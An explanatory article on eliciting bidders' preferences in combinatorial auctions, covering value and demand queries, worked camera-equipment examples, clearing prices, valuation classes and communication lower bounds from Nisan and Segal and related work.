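# Eliciting preferences with demand and value queries in combinatorial markets

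## What do value and demand queries ask, and what are they measured against?

In a combinatorial market, several different goods are sold at the same time to bidders who care which goods they get together. Governments use such markets to sell radio spectrum, because a mobile operator may want licences for two neighbouring regions or for neither. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) also lists landing slots, pollution permits and computing resources as examples. The usual aim is to maximise the total value of the goods to the bidders who receive them. Only the bidders know what the combinations are worth to them, and there are far too many combinations to list, so the auctioneer asks questions. Preference elicitation is the study of which questions to ask, and of how good an allocation the auctioneer can find while most of each bidder's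 preferences stay unknown.

### The model

There are m distinct, indivisible goods and n bidders. A bundle is a set of goods. Each bidder i has a valuation v_i, a function that gives the bidder's monetary value for every bundle S. Blumrosen and Nisan, in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, state the standard assumptions that the empty bundle is worth nothing and that adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value. Economists call the second assumption free disposal, since a bidder can throw away goods it does not want.

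Lehmann and colleagues state two further assumptions. The first is that a bidder judges an outcome by value minus payment, so a bundle worth $10 and bought for $7 leaves a surplus of $3. The second is that a bidder cares only about its own bundle, regardless of who gets the other items. Nearly all of the theory relies on this second assumption, though it is doubtful for a phone company whose closest rival may win the licence for a neighbouring area.

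An allocation gives each bidder a bundle, and no good goes to two bidders. Its welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive. Payments do not count toward welfare because they only move money between the bidders and the auctioneer. The full-information benchmark is the highest welfare that a planner who knew every valuation could reach, and efficiency is the welfare achieved divided by this benchmark.

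A planner with full information would need each bidder's value for every non-empty bundle. With m goods, that is 2^m − 1 values: 7 for three goods, 1,023 for ten, and 1,048,575 for twenty. At thirty goods the count passes one billion, which Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, call "beyond the capabilities of any human or machine". A bidder who named one value per second without stopping would need twelve days for twenty goods and 34 years for thirty. Working out what a single bundle is worth can also be a hard computation, as Hudson and Sandholm (2002) note in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*. In practice, bidders therefore bid on only a few bundles, wasting effort on some they will not win and leaving out others they would have won.

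The objection that nobody can gather all this information predates combinatorial auctions. Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the ground that knowledge of costs and wants exists only as "dispersed bits" held by separate people. Leonid Hurwicz later turned the argument into a comparison of protocols. In a command process, everyone sends the planner a full report, while in a market process, people respond to announced prices with their demands until supply and demand balance. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) cites his remark that the command process ends after two exchanges of information, while the market process may go on for a long time. The proposal that an auctioneer should ask bidders for information selectively goes back to *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2001). Their follow-up, *Partial-revelation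 VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions* (2002), asks bidders which bundle they rank k-th and what a given bundle is worth to them. Hudson and Sandholm soon judged the ranking question somewhat unrealistic, since a bidder who can answer it has probably already valued and sorted every bundle.

An auctioneer can stop asking queries long before it knows the bidders' full valuations. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 for any set with a piece missing. If a second bidder would pay at most $50 for the whole lot, no split can be worth more than $100, so the auctioneer should give the collector everything and does not need to know the values of the many smaller bundles.

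### The two queries

A value query names a bundle S and asks the bidder's value for it. The answer is the number v_i(S).

A demand query states a price p_j for every good j and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. Blum and colleagues compare it to shopping in a store with price tags. The truthful answer is a bundle S that maximizes v_i(S) − Σ_{j∈S} p_j, which may be the empty bundle. The bidder names the bundle but does not say how much it would gain from buying it. If two bundles tie, a fixed rule picks one, and the results of Blumrosen and Nisan hold for any such rule. Some auctions instead set a separate price for each bundle, which need not equal the sum of any item prices.

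The number of queries doesn't measure how much work the bidder does to answer them. A demand query may take much more work to answer than a value query, because the bidder has to find the best of all 2^m bundles of the m items at the stated prices.

### Two bidders and three goods

Suppose Ana and Ben are bidding for a camera body, a lens and a tripod. Ana owns no equipment, so a body without a lens is of little use to her. The body and lens are complements for her, meaning that together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Ben already has some equipment, and each good adds a little less value for him if he also gets another.

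| Bundle | Ana's value | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|
| body | $2 | $4 |
| lens | $2 | $3 |
| tripod | $3 | $6 |
| body, lens | $10 | $6 |
| body, tripod | $5 | $9 |
| lens, tripod | $5 | $8 |
| all three | $12 | $10 |

There are eight ways to divide all three goods between Ana and Ben. Welfare is highest when Ana gets the body and the lens and Ben gets the tripod, so the full-information benchmark is $10 + $6 = $16. The next-best allocation gives everything to Ana, for a welfare of $12.

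The auctioneer sees none of this, but it can record a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for each bundle, as Hudson and Sandholm do. At the start every lower bound is zero and there are no upper bounds.

The first question is a value query to Ana about the body and lens together, and she answers $10. By free disposal, neither good alone can be worth more than $10 to her, and all three goods together must be worth at least $10. Her answer doesn't limit how much the tripod alone could be worth to her.

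The auctioneer next sends Ben a value query about the tripod. He answers $6, so every bundle that contains the tripod is worth at least $6 to him. The auctioneer can now secure $16 of welfare, but it doesn't know whether that is good, because Ben might be willing to pay $1,000 for the body.

The third question is a demand query to Ana at prices of $5 for the body, $4 for the lens and $4 for the tripod. She names the body and the lens, which would give her a surplus of $10 − $9 = $1, because every other purchase would leave her with a loss. The auctioneer already knows that this bundle is worth $10 to her, so it can infer that no bundle would give her a surplus above $1, and therefore that each bundle is worth at most its price plus $1 to her.

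Ben then gets a demand query at the same prices. The tripod leaves him 6 − 4 = $2 and every other bundle leaves him $0 or less, so he names the tripod. Each bundle is worth at most its price plus $2 to him.

Those two limits settle the matter. However the auctioneer splits the goods, Ana's share is worth at most its price plus $1 and Ben's at most its price plus $2. The three prices add up to $13, so no allocation can be worth more than 13 + 1 + 2 = $16, and the auctioneer already has one worth exactly that. Most of the record is still vague:

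| Bundle | Price | Known about Ana | Known about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| body | $5 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 |
| lens | $4 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 6 |
| tripod | $4 | 0 to 5 | 6 |
| body, lens | $9 | 10 | 0 to 11 |
| body, tripod | $9 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 11 |
| lens, tripod | $8 | 0 to 9 | 6 to 10 |
| all three | $13 | 10 to 14 | 6 to 15 |

The auctioneer does not even know that the body and the lens are complements for Ana, because her answers are equally consistent with values of $5 and $5.

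Whoever chose the prices in the example had seen the valuations. At prices of zero, both bidders would have asked for everything, and the auctioneer would have learned nothing beyond what free disposal implies. The main difficulty is finding informative prices. This is easy when there are two bidders and one values each bundle at the sum of its values for the individual goods. Blum and colleagues describe a procedure, which they credit to Nisan, in which the auctioneer asks that bidder for its value for each good, then quotes those values to the other bidder as prices. The second bidder will buy a good only if it adds more to its bundle than the first bidder would lose, so with m goods, m value queries and one demand query find the best allocation.

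### Clearing prices

The prices in the example are clearing prices, which means that every bidder can receive a bundle it most prefers at those prices, no good is sold twice, and unsold goods cost nothing. Economists call such prices together with the allocation a Walrasian equilibrium. The allocation always maximizes welfare, which is the sum of the bidders' surpluses and payments. No other allocation can raise the sum of the surpluses, because every bidder already has the largest surplus that the prices allow. Total payments cannot rise either, because every good with a price above zero already has a buyer. Ana's and Ben's two demand answers would therefore have been enough to prove the allocation optimal, and the two value queries only added the figure of $16.

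Clearing prices do not always exist. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for the body and the lens together but nothing for either alone, while Ben would pay $7 for either one and nothing extra for the other. The best allocation gives both goods to Ana. To keep Ben from buying, each good must cost at least $7, so the pair would cost at least $14, which is more than Ana would pay.

### A ladder of valuation classes

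Whether clearing prices exist and how many questions an auctioneer needs depend on the kinds of valuation bidders may have. Lehmann and colleagues ordered the main classes of valuation that exclude complements in some sense, and *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) restates the order in current terms. The lowest class is additive valuations, under which a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. Each higher class contains the ones below it, plus other valuations.

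Under gross substitutes, raising one good's price never reduces demand for another good. For example, a shopper might pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, but only $10 for both. If the blue shirt's price rises, the shopper may switch to the red one but has no reason to give the red one up. Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that clearing prices exist whenever all bidders have gross substitutes valuations. Gul and Stacchetti proved a near-converse in 1999: for any bidder without a gross substitutes valuation, there are rivals with such valuations for whom the resulting market has no clearing prices.

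A valuation is submodular if a good adds less value the more goods one already has. Submodular valuations need not satisfy gross substitutes. For example, suppose a bidder values three radio masts at $10 for each village served. The north mast serves two northern villages, the south mast serves two southern ones, and the middle mast serves one of each. At prices of $11 for north, $11 for south and $3 for middle, the bidder buys north and south for a surplus of $18, against $17 from the middle mast alone. If the price of the north mast rises to $16, the bidder does best with the middle mast alone. It therefore drops the south mast, whose price has not changed, which violates gross substitutes. Lehmann and colleagues show that gross substitutes valuations make up a set of measure zero among the submodular ones, so results that need gross substitutes cover only a small part of the valuations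 with diminishing returns.

A valuation is XOS if it is the maximum of several additive valuations. For example, a spare room can be an office, where a desk and a chair are worth $2 each, or a gym, where a treadmill is worth $3. All three goods together are worth $4, the value of the office. The desk adds nothing for someone who has only the treadmill, but it adds $1 for someone who also has the chair, because the office is then worth more than the gym. This valuation is not submodular, because under a submodular valuation the desk could not add more value to the larger set of goods.

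Subadditive valuations require only that two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. Suppose there are three identical goods, where any one or two are worth $1 and all three are worth $2. This valuation is subadditive but not XOS, because an additive valuation that values the three goods at $2 in total must value some pair at $1.33 or more, and every pair is worth only $1.

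General valuations, such as Ana's, have no restriction beyond free disposal. An extreme case is the single-minded bidder, who wants one particular bundle and places no value on any bundle that does not contain it.

### Three costs

The simplest measure is the number of queries. *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (2014) contrasts it with the number of bits sent, a measure that lets the auctioneer ask a bidder anything and counts only the length of the messages. A lower bound on bits therefore applies to every kind of question. The two measures can differ greatly. A demand query with bundle prices is one query, but it may have to list a price for each of the 2^m − 1 bundles.

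The third measure is the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of queries all asked before any of them is answered. Dobzinski and colleagues use this number to measure how much interaction a protocol involves, with a single round as the formal version of Hurwicz's command process.

The camera example took four queries, which could fit into one round because none depended on an earlier answer. If values and prices are whole dollars up to 15, each takes four bits, and the name of a bundle takes three. The answers then total 14 bits, and the questions and answers together total 44. Reporting all fourteen values would take 56 bits, so the queries save little with three goods. With twenty goods, a demand query contains twenty prices, while a full report contains over a million values.

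In large markets, it matters how fast the three measures grow with the number of goods. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of that number (m², for example, rises from 400 at twenty goods to 900 at thirty), while exponential growth means doubling with every few goods added. None of the three measures includes computing time, which can be the obstacle by itself. Single-minded bidders can each state their preferences in one line, but Blum and colleagues point out that choosing the best set of winners among many of them is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

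### Guarantees and averages

If the auctioneer gave everything to Ana, welfare would be $12 out of a possible $16, an efficiency of 75 percent and an efficiency loss of 25 percent. Those percentages describe one market, whereas an approximation factor applies to all markets of a given kind. A factor of a, where a is at least 1, means that welfare is at least 1/a of the benchmark whatever the valuations are. A factor of 1 means the allocation is always the best one, and a factor of 2 means welfare is always at least half of the benchmark. One value query per bidder is enough for a crude guarantee, a factor of n, where n is the number of bidders. The auctioneer asks each bidder for its value for all the goods together and gives them all to the bidder with the highest answer. No bidder's share of the best allocation can be worth more to it than all the goods together, so the benchmark is at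 most n times the highest answer.

The number of queries or bits a protocol needs is also usually given for the worst case, the market in which that number is highest. Experiments measure averages instead, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Hudson and Sandholm drew valuations at random, ten markets for each data point, and counted the queries needed to find a best allocation and prove it best. As the number of goods grew, this count shrank toward zero as a fraction of the queries needed for full revelation. The same paper cites the proof that in the worst case, finding even an approximately best allocation requires exponential communication.

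Both findings can be true, because an average applies only to markets generated in the same way. Hudson and Sandholm rejected the existing generators, which gave each bidder bids on only a few bundles and so left almost nothing to elicit. They wrote their own, in which almost every bundle has a positive value to every bidder, but they had no real data to check it against. They note that even published records from real auctions would not be enough, since these contain the bids that bidders chose to make, not their values for the other bundles.

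## Why can no auction guarantee the best allocation with few questions?

The worst-case result that Hudson and Sandholm cite is a theorem of Nisan and Segal. It is a lower bound on the number of bits communicated, so it applies to every kind of question, and it holds even if everyone answers truthfully. The proof needs only two bidders, here called Alice and Bob, whose valuations are always 0 or 1.

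### A warm-up with one good

Nisan and Segal (2002), in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, start with a single good. Suppose Alice and Bob both value it at $3 in one market and at $5 in another, and both markets produce the same transcript, meaning the full record of questions and answers. Then Alice from the $5 market and Bob from the $3 market would also produce that transcript together. Each person's answers depend only on their own value and the conversation so far, so, as Singla (2022) points out in *Hardness for Auctions via Communication Complexity*, each would have to wait for the other to send the first different message, and neither ever does. The same is true of Alice from the $3 market and Bob from the $5 market.

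All four markets therefore share one transcript. The auctioneer sees only the transcript, so the same person gets the good in all four markets, which is wrong in one of the two mixed markets. Each common value must therefore produce a different transcript. If there are 1,024 possible values, there must be at least 1,024 transcripts, and the answers in the longest one must total at least ten bits. The questions don't count toward the ten bits, because the auctioneer chooses each one based on earlier answers.

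### Mirror-image valuations

Now suppose there are m goods, with m even. Both bidders value any bundle of fewer than m/2 goods at 0 and any bundle of more than m/2 goods at 1. A bundle of exactly m/2 goods can be worth 0 or 1, whatever the other half-size bundles are worth. If k is the number of half-size bundles, which is 6 for four goods and 184,756 for twenty, then there are 2^k such valuations.

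Give Alice any one of these valuations, v, and give Bob its mirror image v*, defined by v*(S) = 1 − v(all goods outside S). Bob then likes a half of the goods exactly when Alice does not like the other half. With four goods a, b, c and d, one such pair looks like this:

| Alice gets | Alice's value | Bob gets | Bob's value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | c, d | 0 | 1 |
| a, c | 0 | b, d | 1 | 1 |
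| a, d | 0 | b, c | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 | a, d | 0 | 1 |
| b, d | 1 | a, c | 0 | 1 |
| c, d | 0 | a, b | 1 | 1 |

Uneven splits also have a welfare of 1, because the bidder with the larger share values it at 1 and the other bidder values the smaller share at 0. Every division of the goods is therefore equally good.

Suppose the markets (v, v*) and (w, w*) produce the same transcript, where w is a second valuation and w* is its mirror image. By the argument for one good, the mixed markets (v, w*) and (w, v*) produce it too, so the auctioneer divides the goods the same way in all four markets. The total welfare of this division across the two mixed markets is the sum of the same four values as across the two original markets, so it equals 1 + 1 = 2.

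But v and w differ on some half-size bundle T, say with v(T) = 1 and w(T) = 0. In the market (v, w*), giving T to Alice and the rest to Bob achieves welfare 2, because w* assigns the rest a value of 1 exactly when w assigns T a value of 0. If the auctioneer's division also achieves 2 in this market, it must achieve 0 in the other mixed market, where giving everything to one bidder would achieve 1. The auctioneer therefore fails to find the best allocation in at least one of the two markets.

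So each of the 2^k mirror pairs must have its own transcript, and distinguishing 2^k transcripts takes at least k bits. With twenty goods, that is 184,756 bits. The answer to a demand query is one of 2^20 bundles, so it carries at most 20 bits. The auction therefore needs at least 9,238 demand queries.

The same argument rules out any approximation factor below 2. When the best division has a welfare of 2, every division that falls short has a welfare of at most 1, so an auctioneer who guarantees more than half must find the best division. With two bidders, a small number of queries therefore cannot improve on the guarantee from simply giving everything to the highest bidder.

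Whether the bound matters in practice depends heavily on the number of goods. For twenty goods, the bound is 184,756 bits, or about 23 kilobytes, which a typist at 200 keystrokes a minute could enter in two hours. For forty goods, it is 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take the same typist 164 years.

When values can be any real numbers instead of 0 or 1, the mirror argument shows that an efficient protocol must convey at least 2^m − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder's full report. With two bidders, this bound is met by a simple protocol in which Alice reports her whole valuation and Bob picks the best division. In the worst case, therefore, well-chosen questions can save only one of the two full reports.

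Choosing questions at random does not help either. Harsha and Balaji (2011), in *Applications to auctions and linear programming*, treat each valuation as a list of acceptable half-size bundles. A welfare of 2 is possible exactly when a bundle on Alice's list and a bundle on Bob's list together make up all the items. Checking for such a pair amounts to deciding whether two lists share an entry, a standard hard problem in the study of communication for which even randomized protocols need a number of bits proportional to k.

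The valuations used so far have complements, since half of the goods can be worth 1 while every smaller bundle is worth nothing. But exact efficiency also takes many bits when valuations are submodular. In Nisan and Segal's construction, a bundle of fewer than half the goods is worth 2/m per good, each half-size bundle is worth either 1 − 1/m or 1, and every larger bundle is worth 1. A version of the mirror argument then shows that guaranteeing more than a share 1 − 1/(2m) of the benchmark takes at least k − 1 bits. With twenty goods, any guarantee above 97.5 percent takes at least 184,755 bits. This is a much milder obstacle than being limited to half, because the proof doesn't rule out guaranteeing 97.5 percent itself with fewer bits. If the goods are identical, so that bidders care only about how many they get, the bits needed for any fixed percentage below 100 grow only with the logarithm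 of m.

### More bidders

Nisan and Segal prove that with n bidders and m goods, improving on the crude factor-n guarantee requires communication exponential in m/n². Roughgarden (2015), in *Lower Bounds in Algorithmic Game Theory*, gives the full argument using a catalogue of partitions, each dividing the goods into one part per bidder. For any two different partitions in the catalogue, each bidder's part in the first must overlap every other bidder's part in the second.

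A catalogue contains t partitions of the items, each with one part for each of n bidders, chosen so that two bidders' parts from different partitions always overlap. Each bidder has a private list of partitions from the catalogue, and values a bundle at 1 if it contains the bidder's part of a listed partition and 0 otherwise. If some partition is on every list, using it gives a welfare of n. If no two lists share a partition, welfare cannot exceed 1, because two satisfied bidders would need overlapping parts. An auction that guarantees more than 1/n of the optimal welfare must therefore distinguish these two cases, which requires communicating a number of bits at least proportional to t/n.

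The catalogue can be very long, with roughly e^(m/2n²)/n partitions. Suppose each good in each partition goes to a random bidder. Two given parts from different partitions then fail to overlap with probability (1 − 1/n²)^m, which is at most e^(−m/n²). This is small enough that, in a random catalogue of that length, there is some chance that every two parts from different partitions overlap, so such a catalogue exists.

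If the number of bidders grows as m^(1/2−ε) for some small positive ε, then m/n² equals m^(2ε), and the number of bits grows faster than any fixed power of m. Therefore, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee a factor of m^(1/2−ε) for general valuations. Blumrosen and Nisan show that polynomially many demand queries achieve a factor of about √m, so the two results nearly match.

Unlike the two-bidder bound, this one describes what happens as markets grow and is too small to be useful at ordinary sizes, such as an auction of 100 licences. For n bidders and m goods, the explicit formula in Nisan and Segal is ln 2 · e^(m/(2n²) − 2 ln n) bits. With three bidders, that is about 20 bits for 100 goods and about 10^23 bits for 1,000 goods.

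### Prices as proof

The mirror argument does not depend on the auctioneer starting out ignorant. Suppose an adviser who knows every valuation wants to convince the auctioneer that a certain allocation is best, and each bidder checks the adviser's statement against its own valuation and confirms or rejects it. Convincing the auctioneer still takes k bits. Nisan and Segal's second result explains why, by showing that any such proof must in effect specify prices.

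The prices may differ from bundle to bundle and from bidder to bidder. They support an allocation if each bidder's bundle gives it the largest surplus at the prices it faces, and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. Such prices always exist for a best allocation, since the seller can charge each bidder its exact value for every bundle. The theorem is that any procedure that establishes an allocation is best must also reveal supporting prices.

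In the camera market, the auctioneer's upper bounds after four queries were such prices. At these prices, Ana pays $10 for the body and lens, and Ben pays $6 for the tripod. Neither would gain from any other bundle, because its price is at least its value to that bidder. The seller collects $16, and none of the other seven divisions would bring in more.

The general proof builds prices in much the same way. After the last answer, some set of valuations remains possible for each bidder. The bundle assigned to the bidder gets some starting price. The price of any other bundle is that starting price plus the most by which the bundle's value could still exceed the assigned bundle's value, which is a negative amount if the other bundle must be worth less. At these prices, no bidder can prefer another bundle, and the seller cannot earn more from a different allocation. If the seller could, that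 allocation would have more welfare under some valuations, one for each bidder, that are consistent with the answers, so the auctioneer would not yet have known that the chosen allocation was best.

To check a given set of prices, the auctioneer quotes them in one demand query to each bidder, with ties going to the proposed bundle, and calculates the seller's maximum revenue without further queries. Demand queries with bundle prices are therefore enough to verify efficiency in any market. Segal later extended the idea from efficiency to a large class of other goals, replacing prices with a set of available options for each person.

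But the prices can take as long to describe as the valuations. Lahaie and Dixit (2008), in *Communication Complexity of Auctions*, show this with the mirror pairs. The bidders' surpluses and the seller's revenue add up to welfare, which is the same for every division of the goods. At the division the prices support, each of these amounts is at its maximum. None can be smaller at another division, because another would then have to exceed its maximum to keep the total the same. Each bidder therefore gets the same surplus from every bundle as from the empty one, so the price of every bundle equals the bidder's value for it. Announcing the prices means announcing a complete valuation. The theorem confirms that prices are indispensable here, but it doesn't confirm Hayek's view that they are a compact summary of what people know.

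### Verifying is not finding

*Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* (Nisan and Segal, 2004) shows that quoting prices and asking bidders for their demands is not always the best way to question them, even if every proof of efficiency consists of prices. The paper keeps the two bidders who value small bundles at 0 and large ones at 1, and adds a promise that Alice and Bob each accept more than half of the k ways to split the goods into equal halves. A bidder accepts a split if their share is worth 1 to them. At least one split must then be acceptable to both, and any such split has a welfare of 2. Every allocation that is not such a split is no better than giving all the goods to one bidder.

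A fast protocol finds such a split by repeatedly halving the set of candidates:

1. Divide the remaining candidate splits into two groups of nearly equal size.
2. Ask Alice and Bob how many splits they accept in each group.
3. Keep a group in which their two counts add up to more than the number of splits in it.

Such a group always exists. At the start, the two bidders' counts add up to more than k, so in at least one group they must add up to more than the group's size. The same reasoning applies at every later step. When a single split remains, the counts add up to more than 1, so both bidders accept it.

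With four goods, each split can be named by Alice's half. Suppose Alice accepts ab, ac, bd and cd, while Bob accepts ac, ad, bc and bd. The auctioneer first asks about the group ab, ac and ad. Alice and Bob each accept two of these, and since the total of four exceeds the number of splits in the group, the auctioneer keeps it. The auctioneer then divides the group into ab alone and the pair ac and ad. Only Alice accepts ab, so the total of one does not exceed the one split there. Alice accepts one of the pair and Bob accepts both, for a total of three, so the auctioneer keeps the pair. The auctioneer then asks about ac alone, and the search ends because both accept it.

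Nisan and Segal bound the communication at 4(log2 k)² bits, roughly 1,200 for twenty goods. They also mention a more complicated protocol that needs at most 5.3 log2 k bits, or about 93.

Demand queries do far worse, even with a separate price for every bundle. Any demand-query protocol that guarantees more than giving all the goods to one bidder needs at least k/2 − 1 queries in the worst case, which is 92,377 for twenty goods. Allowing value queries as well does not lower this bound, because in this market a demand query can replace each value query. The auctioneer prices the bundle in question at zero and every other bundle at one half, and the bidder then chooses that bundle if and only if it is worth 1.

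The proof uses an adversary who answers for both bidders and makes up their valuations along the way. The adversary keeps one list of the splits Alice might still accept and another of the splits Bob might still accept. Both lists begin with all k splits. When the auctioneer sends Alice a demand query, the adversary answers as if she accepted exactly the splits on her list. If the answer is a half-size bundle from one of those splits, the adversary crosses that split off Bob's list. It treats queries to Bob the same way, crossing splits off Alice's list. When the auctioneer finally announces a split, the adversary makes sure that split is missing from at least one list.

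Each query removes at most one split, and so does the final announcement. If there were fewer than k/2 − 1 queries, both lists still contain more than k/2 splits, as the promise requires. A split acceptable to both exists, and the auctioneer has not found it. The earlier answers also remain truthful. A split that Alice named can never leave her list, since it is no longer on Bob's, and all that can happen to her other bundles is that some become worthless. Whatever she chose before is still her best choice at those prices. (This step requires a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. Otherwise a bidder could use its choice among tied bundles to send any message at all.)

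The fast protocol has a way of counting, which demand queries lack. Asking for the k-th ranked bundle, a question Hudson and Sandholm considered unrealistic, can provide the counts. If a fixed order settles ties, a short search over ranks reveals how many of the first q bundles are worth 1. Nisan and Segal put the total at no more than 4(log2 k)³ rank questions. Rank questions are useless for selling a single good, because every bidder ranks having it above not having it, so the answers don't reveal who values it most. Nisan and Segal left open whether any restricted set of query types avoids an exponential penalty in every market.

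The separation concerns communication and implies little about the bidder's effort. To answer the first counting question for twenty goods, Alice must know her value for all 184,756 half-size bundles. She sends only a few dozen bits but does all the work of a full report. In practice, an auctioneer would gain little from the fast protocol unless a computer program already held the valuations.

### When a handful of queries is enough

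Nisan and Segal also prove an average-case version, in which the two valuations are drawn at random instead of being invented by an adversary who has heard the questions. Each bidder accepts exactly k/2 + 1 splits, and exactly two splits are acceptable to both. The number of demand queries needed to do better on average, by any fixed amount, than giving everything to one bidder is still exponential in m. For example, an auctioneer who wants a one-in-twelve chance of finding a good split must be prepared to ask at least 181 queries for twenty goods, and at least 64 million for forty.

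One demand query reveals very little about where the two good splits are. Suppose the bidder reveals more than it has to, namely its values for the cheapest 3 ln k splits not yet revealed (about 36 for twenty goods), and the other bidder reveals its values for the same splits. The bidder accepts around half of all splits, so it almost certainly accepts one of these, and the auctioneer can then work out the demand answer from the revealed values. In effect, each demand query lets the auctioneer check about 36 of the 184,756 splits, only two of which are good.

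The result depends on how rarely a split suits both bidders. If the two valuations are instead drawn independently, each from all those that accept k/2 + 1 splits, any given split suits both bidders with probability at least one quarter. The auctioneer can then go through the splits in a fixed order, send each bidder a value query about its half, and find a split that suits both after at most eight queries on average, however many goods there are. Similarly, if each bidder accepts at least two thirds of the splits, at least one third suit both, and picking splits at random takes at most six queries on average. A deterministic protocol can still need k/3 demand queries in the worst case, or 61,586 for twenty goods.

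Nisan and Segal (2006) show that even when two bidders' valuations are drawn independently, reaching 99.5 percent of the best expected welfare can take exponential communication, whatever the type of question. They do not claim that the distributions behind their average-case bounds are realistic, and they allow that real bidders' valuations may be easier. They think whoever proposes an auction should say which valuations it works well for.

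## Does a demand query reveal more than a value query?

Blumrosen and Nisan compare the two types of query by simulation, counting how many queries of one type an auctioneer needs to work out the answer to a single query of the other. The auctioneer can always replace a value query with a modest number of demand queries, but may need exponentially many value queries to replace one demand query.

### Recovering a value from purchases

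Suppose the auctioneer wants to know Ana's value for the body, lens and tripod together, which is $12, but can only quote prices. It takes the goods one at a time and measures how much each adds to the ones before it:

1. Set the price of every good already counted to zero.
2. Set the price of every good other than the next one, including all goods outside the bundle, above any value Ana could have.
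3. Quote a price for the next good and see whether Ana buys it. Each answer halves the range of possible amounts, and the search ends when one amount is left.

Ana gets the goods already counted for free, so she buys the next good exactly when it adds more to their value than it costs. If values are whole dollars from 0 to 15, a price of $16 ensures that she won't buy a good, and prices ending in 50 cents avoid ties. Four queries are then enough to find which of the sixteen possible amounts the next good adds.

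| Next good | Free goods | Prices quoted, and whether Ana buys | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| body | none | $7.50 no, $3.50 no, $1.50 yes, $2.50 no | $2 |
| lens | body | $7.50 yes, $11.50 no, $9.50 no, $8.50 no | $8 |
| tripod | body, lens | $7.50 no, $3.50 no, $1.50 yes, $2.50 no | $2 |

The amounts add up to $12, after twelve demand queries. In general, each good takes t demand queries, where t is the number of bits in a value, so finding the value of a bundle takes at most mt demand queries, where m is the number of goods. For twenty goods and values up to about a million dollars, that is 400. With bundle prices, t queries are enough, because the auctioneer can price every other bundle at the highest possible value and search directly for the price at which the bidder gives up the bundle being valued.

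Any auction that uses value queries can therefore use demand queries instead, with at most a polynomial increase in the number of queries. But the method needs a separate price for each good, so it doesn't work when identical copies must share one price.

### A bundle that value queries cannot find

The reverse simulation fails because a value query tests only one bundle. Blumrosen and Nisan show this with a bidder who values every bundle at $2 per good, except for one hidden bundle of half the goods, which is worth $2 more. A second bidder, whose valuation the auctioneer already knows, values any non-empty bundle at $2 per good plus $1. With twenty goods, the best allocation gives the hidden bundle to the first bidder and the rest to the second, for a total welfare of 22 + 21 = $43. Every other allocation is worth at most $41.

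One demand query, with each good priced at $2.10, finds the hidden bundle. That bundle costs $21 and leaves the first bidder a surplus of $1, while every other non-empty bundle costs more than it is worth to that bidder.

With value queries, the auctioneer has to guess which of the 184,756 bundles of ten goods is the hidden bundle, and each wrong guess rules out only one. The search takes 184,755 queries in the worst case and about 92,000 on average if each bundle is equally likely to be the hidden one.

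In this example, an auctioneer who never finds the hidden bundle still achieves 41/43 of the benchmark, or about 95 percent. For other valuations, the gap in guaranteed welfare between demand and value queries is much wider. There is also a gap when the goal is fairness. In *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) seek to divide items so that the worst-off of n people is as well off as possible. With polynomially many demand queries, their algorithm achieves an approximation factor proportional to √n for subadditive valuations. They cite a proof that even a factor of n^0.99 requires exponentially many value queries.

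### Three other queries

Blumrosen and Nisan include three further types of query in the comparison:

- A marginal-value query names a bundle and one more good, and asks how much the good would add to the bundle's value.
- An indirect-utility query states prices and asks for the largest surplus the bidder could get, but not for the bundle that gives it.
- A relative-demand query states prices and asks which bundle gives the most value per dollar.

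The table gives the number of queries needed to replace one query of each type.

| Query to replace | With value queries | With demand queries | With indirect-utility queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | 1 | mt | 1 |
| marginal value | 2 | t | 2 |
| demand | exponential | 1 | m + 1 |
| indirect utility | exponential | mt + 1 | 1 |
| relative demand | exponential | polynomial | polynomial |

A single indirect-utility query can replace a value query. If the goods in a bundle are free and all others are prohibitively expensive, the largest possible surplus is the bundle's value.

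Finding the demanded bundle takes m + 1 indirect-utility queries. The auctioneer first learns the surplus at the given prices, then raises the price of each good in turn by a small amount. If the surplus falls, every best bundle contains that good, and the auctioneer restores the old price. If the surplus stays the same, some best bundle omits the good, so the auctioneer leaves the price raised to keep the good out. At prices of $5 for the body, $4 for the lens and $4 for the tripod, Ana's surplus is $1. Raising the price of the body or the lens by ten cents lowers her surplus to $0.90, while raising the price of the tripod doesn't change it, so she demands the body and the lens.

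The auctioneer can replace a relative-demand query, which finds the bundle with the most value per dollar, with a series of demand queries, raising all prices in proportion until the bidder stops buying. If the three goods have equal prices, Ana still buys the body and lens at $4.90 each but buys nothing at $5.10, so this pair gives her the most value per good. This search is accurate only to a chosen precision. Relative-demand queries cannot replace any of the other four types, because doubling all of a bidder's values would not change the answers to relative-demand queries.

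### When value queries are enough

The hidden bundle is hard to find because the values of other bundles give no hint of where it is. Under gross substitutes, small bundles are a reliable guide to larger ones, and a greedy procedure finds the demanded bundle:

1. Start with the empty bundle.
2. For each remaining good, calculate how much it would add to the current bundle's value, minus its price.
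3. If the largest of these gains is positive, add that good and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop with the current bundle.

Step 2 takes one value query for each remaining good, so the whole procedure takes at most m(m + 1)/2 queries, or 210 for twenty goods.

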